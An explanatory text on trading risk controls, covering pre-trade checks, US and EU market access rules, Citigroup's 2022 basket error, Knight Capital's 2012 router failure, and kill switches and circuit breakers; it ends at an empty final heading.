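Credit limits differ from most other limits because a lender that sets the limit too high normally loses its own money. Collateral also gives the lender a way to recover the debt without the borrower's cooperation. FTX lacked both safeguards when it lent to Alameda. Most of the money at risk belonged to customers who didn't know about the exemption, Alameda's credit line needed no collateral, and one man controlled both the lender and the borrower.

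Credit Suisse lost its own money, but the staff who dealt with Archegos were more worried about losing the client. The bank earned about $16 million from Archegos in 2020, and its eventual loss equaled more than 300 years of that revenue. The 2019 margin cut was defensible, given the offsetting positions and the bank's stress test. The incentive to protect the bank's money failed in 2020, when the offsetting positions disappeared and the business left the margin low to avoid driving Archegos away.

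In March 2020 Credit Suisse lost $214 million on Malachite, a hedge fund that, like Archegos, had static margin and had exceeded its limits. The bank had earned less than $7 million from Malachite in six years. It began reforms, but by the time Archegos defaulted it had moved only four clients of the business that served Archegos to its new dynamic margin system for swaps. After the default it began moving clients in earnest, and moved 195 in the first 90 days.

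## Pre-trade risk checks: the gate between a program and the market

Credit Suisse's managers had months to act on Archegos's breaches, but a breach by a trading program may leave only seconds. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010), which introduced the US market access rule, gives the example of a faulty program that sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If staff take two minutes to notice, the program will have entered 120,000 orders worth $720 million.

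Software therefore has to test each order before it leaves the firm. A broker or trading firm usually runs several of these pre-trade checks in a row, and an order that fails any of them doesn't reach the market.

### The steps

Firms differ in the sequence of checks, but a typical gate works like this:

1. The software looks up whether this trader or program may trade this share at all.
2. It compares the order's price with the current market price. A *price collar* rejects an order that is too far away, for example by more than 5%.
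3. It compares the number of shares, and their value in money, with the maximum for a single order.
4. It compares the order with recent ones, and rejects it if it looks like a duplicate or if the program has sent too many messages in the last second.
5. It adds the order to the account's existing exposure and compares the result with a credit limit, a capital limit or a position limit.
6. If the order has passed every test, the software adds it to the running total and sends it to the exchange. Otherwise it sends the program a rejection and leaves the total as it was.

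These steps catch different errors. The SEC describes someone who means to buy 2,000 shares at $2 and instead enters an order for 2 shares at $2,000. Both orders are worth $4,000, so a cap on value would treat them the same, but a price collar would reject the mistaken one. The faulty program that sends 1,000 orders a second would pass the collar and the size caps, because each order is worth only $6,000 and has a normal price. A message limit would stop it almost at once, and without one, a $10 million credit limit would stop it in less than two seconds.

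### Counting open orders

The exposure test in step 5 uses the earlier rule for position limits: the current position, the open buy orders and the new buy order must together stay within the limit. Suppose a program has a limit of 10,000 shares, holds 6,000, has open orders to buy 3,000 more and sends a new order to buy 2,000. The total is 11,000, so the gate refuses the new order. If the gate ignored the open orders, it would count only 8,000 shares and let the new order through.

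This test is enough to keep the position within the limit. When a buy order fills, shares move from the open orders to the position, so the sum of the two stays the same. Sales and cancellations reduce the sum. Only new buy orders can increase it, and the gate tests every one. This argument is short enough for a computer to check.

The software also has to keep the total correct. If the total stands at 9,000 and two orders for 1,000 shares arrive at the same time, each could pass on its own, but together they would bring the total to 11,000. The software therefore has to check and update the total in a single step. It must also keep counting an order that the program has asked to cancel until the exchange confirms the cancellation, because the order may fill before then.

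Counting every open order in full can greatly overstate exposure, because some strategies constantly place and withdraw orders and only a small share of them fill. The SEC therefore lets brokers discount open orders if they base the discount on a reasonable model and keep checking the model's accuracy. If only 10% of orders usually fill, the 5,000 shares in the example's open and new orders would count as 500, and the total would be 6,500. But buy orders tend to fill together when the price drops sharply, so the program could end up with 11,000 shares while their value is falling.

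A broker whose customers trade on several exchanges may have a separate gate at each, and the SEC allows the broker to divide a customer's credit limit among them. A customer with a limit of $1 million and access to five exchanges could have $200,000 at each, but the broker couldn't use an unused limit at one exchange as a reason to raise the limit at another. The customer's total stays within $1 million even if the gates never exchange information. But a customer who wants to trade on only one exchange gets a fifth of the credit. Ye and Tan's budgets for AI agents divide a total in a similar way.

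### What the US rule requires

Before the market access rule (Rule 15c3-5), some brokers let customers send orders to exchanges under the broker's identity without any pre-trade checks, a practice the industry called *naked access*. The broker was legally responsible for the trades but might not know about them. The rule ended the practice, with compliance due by July 2011.

The rule in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011) covers brokers and dealers with direct access to an exchange or similar trading system, whether they trade for customers or for themselves. Their controls must be "reasonably designed" to enforce the credit and capital thresholds, which apply in the aggregate for each customer and for the firm. Where appropriate, the firm must also set narrower thresholds, for example by sector or security.

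The controls must also reject orders that look like mistakes, including apparent duplicates and orders with an unreasonable price or size. The firm can judge price and size order by order or over a short period. Other provisions require the firm to block trades that a customer isn't allowed to make, allow access only to authorised people and give surveillance staff immediate reports of completed trades.

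The firm must have direct and exclusive control of its pre-trade checks. It can buy the software from a supplier, but the SEC requires the supplier to be independent of the customer, because a customer that ran the checks would be "policing itself". A firm may assign some regulatory checks by written contract to a customer that is itself a registered broker, but it may not assign the credit and capital thresholds.

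The firm must review the controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply with the rule and that the review took place. Knight Capital was subject to these requirements in 2012, and the SEC found that it had broken the rule.

### What the EU requires

The EU's technical standard for algorithmic trading is more specific about the controls. Its article on pre-trade checks, in *Resilience of Trading Systems*, requires price collars, maximum order values, maximum order volumes and message limits. Firms must immediately count every order they send toward these limits, and the article doesn't mention a discount for orders that are unlikely to fill. Firms also need a throttle that switches a trading system off after a set number of repeated executions. Only a designated member of staff may switch the system back on.

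The standard allows a firm to send an order that its own pre-trade checks have blocked, but only for a specific trade in exceptional circumstances. The risk management function must verify the release and a designated person must authorise it, so the trader can't just resubmit the order.

After an order leaves the firm, it faces further checks at the exchange. The FCA's *Article 20 Pre-trade and post-trade controls*, from the corresponding standard for exchanges, requires exchanges to run their own price collars and size limits. According to ESMA (2017), exchanges must also give *clearing members*, the firms that guarantee their clients' trades, tools to screen each order against the limits they have set for the client.

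Under both the US and EU rules, a firm that gives clients direct access to a market should control the pre-trade checks on their orders. ESMA expects the firm to keep sole authority over these checks, even if the clients also run their own. For the annual review, EU firms assess themselves against the standard article by article, and senior management approves the result.

The EU's most recent guidance followed a review of how firms use these controls. Mondo Visione's *ESMA Finds Convergence Opportunities For Pre-Trade Controls* (2025) reported that most firms had made them part of their trading and risk management. However, ESMA found that practices varied and were not always robust. In its February 2026 briefing, ESMA expects firms to apply all the controls to every instrument they trade by algorithm, or to justify any omission in their annual assessment. It also suggests retesting a system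 after changing its risk thresholds or retraining a machine-learning component, because small adjustments can add up to a significant untested change. The briefing is non-binding guidance on a binding standard.

### Citigroup's $444 billion basket

ESMA's review followed a sudden fall in Nordic share prices on 2 May 2022, the same day as a typing error at Citigroup in London. In 2024, the FCA and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises the financial soundness of large UK banks and investment firms, published detailed accounts of the error.

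A trader wanted to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million to hedge part of a client's trade. One of the usual tools for building the basket was unavailable, so the trader entered the trade directly into the bank's order system. The screen had separate fields for the basket's value and the number of index units, and the trader typed 58 million into the units field. Each unit was worth more than $7,600, so the system created sell orders worth $444 billion across 349 companies.

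The trader checked the basket's value, but the price feed for that field was down and the software had substituted a price of −1, so the screen showed −58,000,000, which looked right. Other fields showed the correct total, but the trader didn't check them.

A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, 65 of them hard blocks and the rest soft. Only the first 18 were visible without scrolling, and the trader clicked "Override soft warnings" without reading the whole list. Another box gave the value of the remaining orders, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

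| Stage | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Basket created by mistake | 349 | $444bn |
| Cancelled by hard blocks | 58 | $248bn |
| Not accepted by the trading system | 7 | $7bn |
| Sent to the trading algorithm | 284 | $189bn |
| Suspended after trading had begun | 242 | $163bn |
| Never suspended | 42 | $24.6bn |

Citigroup's controls stopped $255 billion of orders before they reached the algorithm, though $7 billion of that was due to missing data and markets closed for a holiday. The algorithm sold $1.4 billion of shares in about 14 minutes. An index of European shares fell by just over 4% within the first five minutes, and the bank lost $48 million.

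The trader recognised the error first, after seeing an unexpected and growing short position in a risk report. A team covering for absent colleagues had not passed on 284 alerts about large orders. Another monitoring team sent an email 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the basket. The FCA fined the firm £27.8 million and the PRA fined it £33.9 million.

### The missing limit on the total

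The order system had hard limits of $2 billion and 200 million shares on each company's order, but no limit on the whole basket. If the $444 billion had been spread evenly, each order would have been worth about $1.3 billion, and the value limit would have stopped none of them.

Citigroup's New York desk introduced a hard limit on the total in 2013, and by 2022 it was $4 billion. The bank added the same limit in London 11 days after the error. That limit is about 70 times the value of the basket the trader wanted to sell, so it would not stop many smaller mistakes.

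The FCA concluded that a hard limit on total value would have stopped the entire basket. That is probably right, but it depends on what the software does when data are missing. The London desk already had a soft limit of $100 million on the total. On the day, the system lacked the market data to calculate the total, so the warning showed only that the figure was unavailable, and the trader would have had to scroll to the bottom of the list to see it. A hard limit could fail in the same way unless it rejects any basket whose value it can't calculate.

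Another hard limit could also have stopped the basket. It blocked any order larger than 95% of a stock's average daily trading volume. But Citigroup applied it only to orders that bypassed its algorithms, and this basket went through one.

Partial blocking still greatly reduced the damage. The hard blocks removed more than half of the basket's value. The algorithm split the rest into small pieces to sell over the day, which gave the trader time to cancel. In the meantime, suspensions stopped most of the orders. One control suspended trading in a company's shares if the price moved by 15%. Citigroup had raised that threshold from 5% when markets became volatile in March 2020 and hadn't reviewed it since. At 5%, the control would have suspended more orders.

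The orders that got through the hard blocks were still worth more than 3,000 times the intended basket. They were also a poor hedge, because the value limit had removed the largest orders, so the rest no longer matched the index.

Citigroup had lost money on a partly blocked trade before. In May 2018 a client asked it to buy and sell the same 3.5 million shares at the closing price, which would have left the bank with no position. According to the PRA, the exchange rejected both orders because each exceeded the exchange's €20 million limit. Staff noticed only the rejected buy order, split it in two and submitted 2 million shares of it in time for the close. They found the rejected sell order too late. The purchase pushed up the price, which fell back the next morning, and the bank lost $2.7 million. A gate should therefore be able to accept or reject linked orders as a group.

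### Overriding a warning

A better pop-up might have prevented the 2022 error, but the trader also dismissed a box that showed $196 billion in a short table. Citigroup's traders were used to dismissing warnings. After a smaller incident in November 2020, a trader on the same kind of desk said the pop-up appeared frequently because of problems with market data and price limits. According to the PRA, internal auditors had reported a few months before that incident that nobody was monitoring whether equity traders' overrides were appropriate.

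People learn to ignore a warning that is usually wrong, so a soft limit needs a threshold that normal trading rarely reaches. It also helps if someone other than the trader sees the warning. ESMA now recommends that several soft blocks in a row trigger an alert to the staff who monitor trading in real time.

Hard limits have a similar weakness if traders can change them. Between January 2020 and February 2021, traders in another part of Citigroup made about 985 changes to the maximum value in a system that quotes prices to clients. The changes needed approval from a risk committee, but the traders didn't know that. Only 31 of the changes raised the maximum, but an unapproved increase is enough to defeat the limit.

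### What the checks cost

Every check takes time, and some traders compete over millionths of a second. Naked access appealed to customers partly because their orders didn't have to pass through the broker's systems. The US rule removes that advantage by requiring every broker to run checks, although a broker with faster checks can still attract customers.

Checks also reject good orders. When the SEC proposed its rule, some firms objected that duplicate orders are hard to identify. For example, a program that splits a large order into equal pieces may send many identical orders on purpose. The SEC kept the requirement but told brokers to consider each customer's trading patterns and order history.

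The easiest way to avoid false rejections is to set a limit so high that no genuine order reaches it. Citigroup's limit of $2 billion for each company was about 12,000 times the average order in the basket the trader intended. The desk also handled much larger trades, so the limit had to be well above that average, but the bank cut it to $250 million three days after the error. The SEC's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) advises brokers to be ready to show why they chose a threshold and how it meaningfully limits their exposure. A broker could do that by comparing the threshold with the largest genuine orders of the past year.

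The Senior Supervisors Group's *Algorithmic Trading Briefing Note* (2015), by financial supervisors from ten countries and the EU, recommends running similar checks in several systems, even if this seems wasteful, because a later control may catch an error that an earlier one missed. In January 2021 Citigroup's equities business asked its technology team to switch off some checks in the system that routes orders to exchanges, because an earlier system already performed them. A software bug also switched off the router's checks for duplicate orders, volume and price.

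In May the router began generating about 600 orders a second for a single stock. An exchange noticed the problem. By the time Citigroup's staff stopped the router, it had generated 1,066,493 orders. The bank's own monitors had received no alert because the bug had switched off the check that produced the alerts.

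## Knight Capital, 2012: why the limits did not stop the losses

On the morning of 1 August 2012, a router at Knight Capital, which handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, spent 45 minutes buying and selling shares that no customer had asked for. Citigroup's router malfunction of May 2021 resembled this one. The fullest account of the Knight case is the SEC's settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), which Knight agreed to without admitting or denying the findings.

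### An old function on one server

The router received customers' orders, known as *parent orders*, and split them into smaller *child orders* for exchanges and other trading venues. One of its functions, Power Peg, counted the shares traded for each parent order and stopped sending child orders once the parent order was filled.

Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the share counter to an earlier point in the router's code so that another application could use it. Nobody retested Power Peg, which could no longer detect when an order was complete. The defect did no harm for seven years because no order triggered Power Peg.

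In July 2012 Knight prepared for a New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) programme for small investors' orders, due to start on 1 August. Knight's programmers wrote new code to replace Power Peg and reused the *flag*, a yes-or-no setting, that had once switched Power Peg on. Setting the flag to "yes" would now start the new function on servers that had the new code, but it would start Power Peg on any server that still had the old code.

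Knight installed the new code in stages from 27 July, and a technician missed one of the eight servers. No second technician checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure that required a check.

The mistake produced warnings before the market opened on 1 August. From 8:01, orders for early trading caused an internal system to send a group of staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and an error described as "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed the emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived. The engineer John Allspaw asks in *Counterfactual Thinking, Rules, and The Knight Capital Accident* (Kitchen Soap, 2013) whether the system had sent such emails before and whether the recipients trusted them. If staff received dozens of harmless error messages every morning, these 97 were a weaker warning than they now seem.

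### Forty-five minutes

When the market opened at 9:30, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. The eighth started Power Peg, which kept sending child orders however many shares it had already traded. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the parent orders were complete but didn't pass this information to the router.

The router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million *executions*, or completed trades, in 154 stocks. That is about 19,000 trades per customer order, averaging about 100 shares each. By the end, Knight was long about $3.5 billion in 80 stocks and short about $3.15 billion in the other 74. In 37 stocks, Knight's trades made up more than half of the volume and the price moved by more than 10%.

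The NYSE called Knight at about 9:35, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted on Slashdot, but Knight's traders and supervisors struggled to find the source of the problem. *Trading Program Ran Amok, With No ‘Off’ Switch* (Silver-Greenberg, Popper and de la Merced, 2012) reported that some Knight employees had also sent their managers alarmed messages within minutes of the opening.

In one attempted repair, Knight's staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. This made the problem worse, because flagged orders on those servers then started Power Peg too. Allspaw finds the response unsurprising, since engineers often return to the last working version when new software misbehaves, but in this case the old version was the faulty one. If the router shared orders evenly among its servers, the removal exposed up to eight times as many incoming orders to the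 fault.

The NYSE called several more times and then decided to shut the firm off, according to the Journal's sources. Knight still had to get rid of the shares. It cut its positions from about $7 billion to $4.6 billion by the end of the day, according to press reports cited by Advanced Trading, and Goldman Sachs agreed to buy shares from it at a discount.

Knight couldn't undo most of the trades. The NYSE reviewed 148 stocks and cancelled trades in only the six whose prices had moved at least 30% from the opening, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Glitch prompts NYSE to cancel some trades in six firms’ shares* (2012). Lincoln Daily News (2012) reported that Knight also asked the SEC for relief and didn't get it.

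Knight first estimated the loss at $440 million. Its annual report, *Form 10-K*, puts the pre-tax loss at $457.6 million, almost two and a half times the previous year's pre-tax profit. The SEC puts the loss above $460 million. Investors rescued the firm within days by buying new shares at about $1.50 each, and Knight merged with another trading firm, Getco, in July 2013.

### Where the controls were

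Knight checked for erroneous orders in its customer interface, its order management system and the system that filled customer orders internally. Because all of these checks came before the router, they could test the 212 parent orders, which were genuine, but not the millions of child orders the router then created.

The router had a price control that limited the price of a parent order, and so of its child orders, to within 9.5% of the best market price when the order arrived. The control didn't apply to the 212 orders, because Knight received them before the opening and meant to send them to the opening auction. Even if it had applied, it would not have blocked child orders in stocks whose prices moved less than 9.5%.

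Some trading groups at Knight had position limits, but these did not count outstanding orders. Knight also had no firm-wide capital limit that could automatically block orders. One trading group did have a system that shut down certain strategies when they exceeded their profit-and-loss limits, so Knight knew how to build an automatic stop.

The unwanted shares went into Knight's 33 Account, which held, among other things, trades that its systems couldn't match to the unfilled part of any parent order. The account's growth was therefore a fairly direct sign that the router was trading too much. The account had a gross position limit of $2 million, and by the end it was more than 3,000 times over that limit. But Knight hadn't connected the limit to anything that could stop the router. Staff also couldn't quickly tell where the new positions came from, because the account held positions from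 other sources.

Senior staff saw the 33 Account growing at the opening on PMON, Knight's main risk monitor, which displayed positions after trades had taken place. PMON couldn't block orders and sent no automatic alerts about the firm's exposure. It didn't display limits either, so the person watching had to know that the account had a $2 million limit. PMON's figures also lagged in heavy trading, and on 1 August they were inaccurate.

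The last control was the staff's ability to disconnect the router. Knight had no procedure for when to do this, and it relied mainly on its technology team to find the fault while the router was still trading. Someone with clear authority could have disconnected the router at 9:35 without knowing anything about Power Peg.

*Systemic failures and organizational risk management in algorithmic trading* (Min and Borch, 2022) describes automated markets as so tightly connected that they leave little room for human intervention. That explains why Knight's staff couldn't have prevented the first few million dollars of unwanted trades, but much less of what happened over the following 40 minutes. David Lauer, a former high-speed trader, told the New York Times that he would have been surprised if the unwanted trading had lasted even a minute or two.

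### Earlier reviews

Knight had reviewed its controls before the market access rule took effect in July 2011 and concluded that they complied. The review mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended. Knight didn't consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned, or that PMON couldn't block an order. It could have confirmed that every control on the list worked and still overlooked the main problem, which was a missing control.

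The list was also incomplete. A draft from September 2011 left out the Electronic Trading Group, a major source of Knight's orders. Knight did not add another important desk, the lead market maker for certain securities, until July 2012.

That desk had already made an expensive error in October 2011, after Knight tested its disaster recovery systems over a weekend with made-up data. On Monday morning the desk was still using the test data to generate quotes, and Knight lost nearly $7.5 million. Afterwards Knight restricted the quoting system to market hours, made it stop quoting after a trade and added a check of the test data to a recovery checklist.

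These repairs to one system were sensible, but Knight didn't ask whether its other systems could also send large numbers of bad orders, or what would stop them. The SEC criticised Knight for responding too narrowly and for not properly considering why its controls had failed to limit the harm. If Knight had introduced a general limit on erroneous orders after that loss, the limit would have been in place the following August.

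In March 2012 Knight's chief executive signed the annual certification that the rule requires, but it stated that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, not that its controls and procedures complied. The SEC treated this as a violation but accepted that the wording was an accident. The chief executive and the eight senior employees whose certifications supported his all believed they were certifying compliance. Better wording would not have changed the router, and the more serious problem was that these nine people believed the controls were adequate based on reviews that had never considered a faulty router.

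The SEC fined Knight $12 million in its first case under the rule. It also required the firm to hire an independent consultant to review, among other things, the automatic link between firm-wide capital limits and order entry.

### Hindsight

The SEC lists several steps that could have prevented the accident: a second check of the installation, a system for acting on the emails, and a retest of Power Peg in 2005. Allspaw objects to this kind of reasoning because decisive moments that look obvious after an accident rarely looked obvious to the staff at the time. He also argues that a list of broken rules doesn't explain why the staff acted as they did. For example, the SEC's order leaves open why the technician believed that all eight servers had the new code.

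This is a fair criticism of the three steps, because each deals with one mistake. It applies less to the missing check between the router and the market. A commenter on Allspaw's essay pointed out that the SEC had already required such controls in 2010. Such a check also doesn't depend on predicting the fault, and would have worked the same way if a new bug, a wrong setting or bad data had made the router send too many orders.

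One check that could have stopped the losses, suggested by the SEC, compares the orders that leave the router with those that enter it. For each parent order, the shares already traded plus those in open child orders should never exceed the number the customer asked for. This rule needs no dollar limit, and it would have stopped Power Peg at the first excess order. The counter that Knight moved in 2005 did essentially the same thing, but a separate check outside the router would have kept working after that change.

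The comparison wouldn't catch a mistaken parent order, because the child orders would match it. A limit on the firm's total exposure could catch that mistake too, if it was large enough.

### What an enforced limit would have done

The unwanted positions reached $6.65 billion in 45 minutes, an average of about $2.5 million a second. If they grew at a constant rate, the 33 Account would have passed its $2 million limit after 0.8 seconds.

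The positions didn't grow at a constant rate. Silver-Greenberg and her colleagues' newspaper found that total NYSE trading volume was 12% above its recent average in the first minute and 116% above it in the third, and peaked at 9:58. Even if the positions grew at only a tenth of their average rate at first, they would have reached $2 million in about eight seconds.

A hard limit of $2 million might have been too strict for normal business because the account held several kinds of positions, but Knight could have set a much higher limit. The table assumes the same constant rate, a check that blocks all further orders at the limit, and a loss of 6.9% of the position, as in the actual event.

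| Enforced limit | Time until it blocks orders | Estimated loss |
|---|---|---|
| $2m | 0.8 seconds | $0.14m |
| $20m | 8 seconds | $1.4m |
| $200m | 81 seconds | $14m |
| $1bn | 6.8 minutes | $69m |

The estimates for the lower limits are probably too high, because Knight's own trading moved prices and made its losses worse. If someone had disconnected the router after two minutes, Knight would have been left with about $300 million of positions and, on the same assumptions, would have lost about $20 million.

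The check would have needed to count orders as they left the router. Knight's other checks ran before the router, where this one would have counted only the 212 customer orders. If it had taken its total from PMON, a ten-second delay would have let through another $25 million of trades.

Knight's limit of $2 million was already strict, but it was not enforced, so lowering it would have changed nothing. An enforced limit of $200 million would have prevented about 97% of the loss. Knight needed a check at the last point before its orders reached the market. Almost any reasonable limit would have worked there, though one of $10 billion would have blocked nothing.

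## Kill switches and circuit breakers: what stopping a system does and does not do

Knight had no procedure for disconnecting its router, and even a prompt disconnection would have left the firm holding every position it had already built up. "Stopping" a trading program can mean several things that leave the firm in quite different states.

| Action | Who can usually trigger it | Typical signal | Speed | What remains |
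|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse new orders | The firm, its broker or the exchange | A limit on exposure or messages | Immediate if automatic | All positions, and open orders that can still fill |
| Cancel open orders | The firm, its broker or the exchange | An exposure limit or a person's decision | Usually under a second after the decision | All positions, including half-finished hedges |
| Disconnect | The firm or the exchange | Faulty behaviour | Immediate after the decision | All positions, and perhaps the open orders |
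| Close out positions | The firm, or its broker after a missed margin call | A default or a loss limit | Minutes to weeks | A realised loss, and often a worse market price |
| Pause the whole market | The exchange | A large or fast price change | Immediate if automatic | Everyone's positions, which nobody can reduce on that market during the pause |

A *kill switch* stops one firm or program, usually by refusing its new orders and cancelling its open ones, whereas a *circuit breaker* pauses a whole market.

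A firm can also lose its connection by accident. Its open orders then stay at the exchange, where other traders can fill them at prices the firm would have wanted to change. Many exchanges therefore offer *cancel-on-disconnect*. The firm's computer and the exchange's send each other short signals, and if the firm's signals stop for a set time, the exchange cancels the firm's open orders. This wouldn't have helped Knight, whose router stayed connected throughout. A brief network fault can also trigger the mechanism and cancel orders the firm wanted to keep.

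### Stopping half of a hedge

Suppose a firm owns $10 million of shares and has sold $10 million of futures on them, so a change in the share price hardly affects it. To close both positions, the firm places orders to sell the shares on one exchange and buy back the futures on another. The stock exchange's kill switch then cancels the share orders, but the futures orders fill. The firm now owns $10 million of unhedged shares and would lose $500,000 if the price fell 5%, whereas it would have lost almost nothing before the kill switch cancelled its orders.

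Cancelling the orders on both exchanges at once would have preserved the hedge, but only if neither set of orders had begun to fill. If the firm had already bought back $6 million of the futures, it would be left with $6 million of unhedged shares. If the switch also blocked new orders, the firm couldn't repair the hedge.

Options are harder still, because a program has to keep trading to stay hedged. Book B, the collection of sold put options described earlier, initially behaves like $1 million of shares, so a program could hedge it by selling $1 million of shares short. If someone switches the program off and the price then falls 20%, the options behave like about $40 million of shares, and the original hedge covers only a fortieth of that amount.

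A gentler stop lets the firm send only orders that reduce its exposure. Which orders qualify depends on how exposure is measured. In the example with futures, buying them back cuts the firm's gross notional from $20 million to $10 million but raises its net exposure from zero to $10 million. A rule that allowed every reduction in gross notional would therefore permit the trade that caused the trouble.

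### The firm's own switch

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires firms that trade by algorithm to have "kill functionality", the ability to cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders immediately, on every exchange they use. Firms must also know which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each order, which lets them stop one program and leave the rest running. Their monitoring systems must alert staff within five seconds of a relevant event.

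Cancelling orders leaves existing positions open, so the regulation also requires plans for managing them. The firm must be able to shut down an algorithm without causing disorderly trading, and must review and test its arrangements every year.

ESMA's *Kill functionality* (2017) allows firms to use a combination of switches and procedures instead of a single kill switch, provided that they can immediately withdraw all orders, or any chosen subset, with one decision.

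An operator who cancels only some orders needs to choose them carefully. CQG's *Emergency Controls*, a help page for trading software built to meet the EU rule, describes options to cancel orders by customer, trader, contract or algorithm, or to cancel only buy orders or only sell orders. In the hedging example, cancelling only the sell orders would stop the share sales but let the futures purchases continue. The software asks the operator to confirm the request, but Citigroup's trader clicked through two confirmation boxes in 2022.

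### Switches at the exchange

A firm may be unable to stop its own malfunctioning system. The FCA's *Article 18 Prevention of disorderly trading conditions* requires exchanges to be able to suspend a member on their own initiative or at the request of the member, its clearing member or the regulator. Exchanges must also be able to cancel a member's orders if the member is technically unable to cancel them itself.

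After the Knight accident, a group of US exchanges and trading firms proposed switches that would act automatically. The Industry Working Group (2012) explained in a letter to the SEC that most prices had not moved far enough to trigger the existing circuit breakers for single stocks. It proposed measuring the firm's trading instead. For each stock, an exchange would subtract the shares the firm had sold since the opening from those it had bought, and convert the result into money. It would then add up the results for all stocks, counting short positions as positive:

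exposure = Σ |*n*ᵢ| × *S*ᵢ,

where *n*ᵢ is the net number of shares of stock *i* and *S*ᵢ its price. By this measure, Knight's final exposure was $6.65 billion. Subtracting its short positions from its long ones would have given only $350 million.

The exchange would warn the firm at set percentages of its limit and cut off its access at 100%. Nasdaq adopted a similar switch in 2014. In the rule as published by GovInfo, warnings go out at 50%, 75%, 85%, 90% and 95%. A firm with a $200 million limit that built up positions at Knight's average rate would get its first warning after about 41 seconds and lose access about 41 seconds later.

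Nasdaq lets each firm choose its own limit and change it during the day. Markets Media's *Stronger trading safeguards needed* reported a concern that firms would set high limits because they would be reluctant to cut themselves off.

Each exchange also counts only part of a firm's trading. Nasdaq says its calculation leaves out orders that it passes on to other exchanges. A market maker that buys $50 million of a stock on one exchange and sells it on another has no net position, but each exchange counts $50 million. Undercounting is more dangerous. DTCC, whose subsidiary clears US share trades, counted 17 US stock exchanges in a report that used figures from 2020. With a limit of $100 million on each, a faulty program could build up $1.7 billion before the last exchange stopped it. DTCC's report still listed net-exposure limits at exchanges as a recommendation, years after the Industry Working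 Group proposed them.

### Five seconds on 6 May 2010

Circuit breakers respond to price moves, regardless of who caused them. In the US, share trading pauses for at least 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% from the previous day's close, and again if it falls 13%, according to Stake's *Wall St circuit breaker trading halts*. Neither pause applies after 3:25 in the afternoon. A 20% fall ends trading for the day. The usual justification, according to *Critical Market Crashes*, is that brokers need time to contact clients for new instructions or more margin.

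Some futures exchanges also use pauses of a few seconds, too short for anyone to make a phone call. The best-known test of such a pause came in the *flash crash* of 6 May 2010, when US share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. The staffs of the CFTC and SEC reconstructed the crash in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010).

At 2:32 p.m., when traders were already nervous, a mutual fund group started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500, worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to account for 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. High-speed traders bought some of the contracts and quickly resold them to one another, which raised the volume and made the program sell faster. Few other buyers remained. The price fell 1.7% in the 15 seconds before it reached its low.

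At 2:45:28, an automatic control at the CME exchange paused E-mini trading for five seconds. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders, but the exchange didn't match buy and sell orders (IFM 2011). The control was meant to prevent a chain reaction of *stop-loss orders*, which sell automatically once the price falls to a set level.

The CFTC and SEC staff found that selling pressure eased during the pause and more buyers appeared. When trading resumed, prices stabilised and soon began to rise. The mutual fund's program kept selling until about 2:51, so the recovery began without anyone stopping the program that had started the fall.

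This is good evidence for the pause, though it comes from one event and the price might have turned around then anyway. A committee advising the CFTC and SEC thought the control had worked well but warned that five seconds could be too short after major news, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*. That seems right because a short pause gives buyers time to return but doesn't give them a reason to buy if the news is bad. CME has kept using pauses, and Topstep's *CME Velocity Logic* describes them as typically lasting two to ten seconds when prices move too fast and too few orders are waiting.

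The futures pause did not protect individual shares. Many trading firms had programmed their systems to stop when prices moved sharply, and so many stopped at once that some shares had almost no buyers. More than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% away from prices moments earlier, some at a penny a share. Each firm had a sensible reason to stop, but together they made the crash in those shares much worse.

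### Selling before the halt

A trader who expects a halt may sell early to avoid being stuck. If enough traders do this, they push the price towards the threshold and cause the halt they feared. Economists call this the *magnet effect*. *The illiquidity network of stocks in China's market crash* (2020) summarises Avanidhar Subrahmanyam's theory of the effect, in which a circuit breaker can increase both trading and price swings near the threshold. Traders may instead calm down as the price approaches the threshold, which is called a *cooling-off effect*.

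Most of the evidence comes from daily price limits on single stocks, and it is divided. *Statistical Properties and Pre-hit Dynamics of Price Limit Hits* (2015) cites studies that found a magnet effect in Taiwan and South Korea, and one on Treasury bond futures that found that prices tended to reverse instead. *The cooling-off effect of price limits in the Chinese stock markets* (2018) analysed trading in mainland Chinese shares from 2000 to 2011 and found a cooling-off effect, especially before prices hit the lower limit. The 2020 study on illiquidity reports a magnet effect in China, based on sell orders that grew the longer a stock stayed illiquid. This evidence is weaker because bad news could cause both.

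Single-stock limits may also be a poor guide to breakers that close a whole market. *Comparing effects of price limit and circuit breaker in stock exchanges* (2023) found that, in a simulated market, the two controls prevented falls about equally well when they used the same price range and time window. It also cites earlier work suggesting that a breaker on a share index can set off a sharp fall as the index nears the threshold.

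China's stock market circuit breaker seems to have hastened selling in January 2016. The new breaker paused trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. On 7 January, the fall reached 7% within about two minutes of the market reopening from the first halt. The regulator suspended the breaker after four trading days. Bad economic news was probably part of the cause, but the thresholds were so close together that anyone who wanted to sell after the first halt had to hurry. The first two US thresholds are six percentage points apart. The first triggered a pause on four days in March 2020, and the market did not fall to the second on any of those days.

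### When stopping spreads the damage

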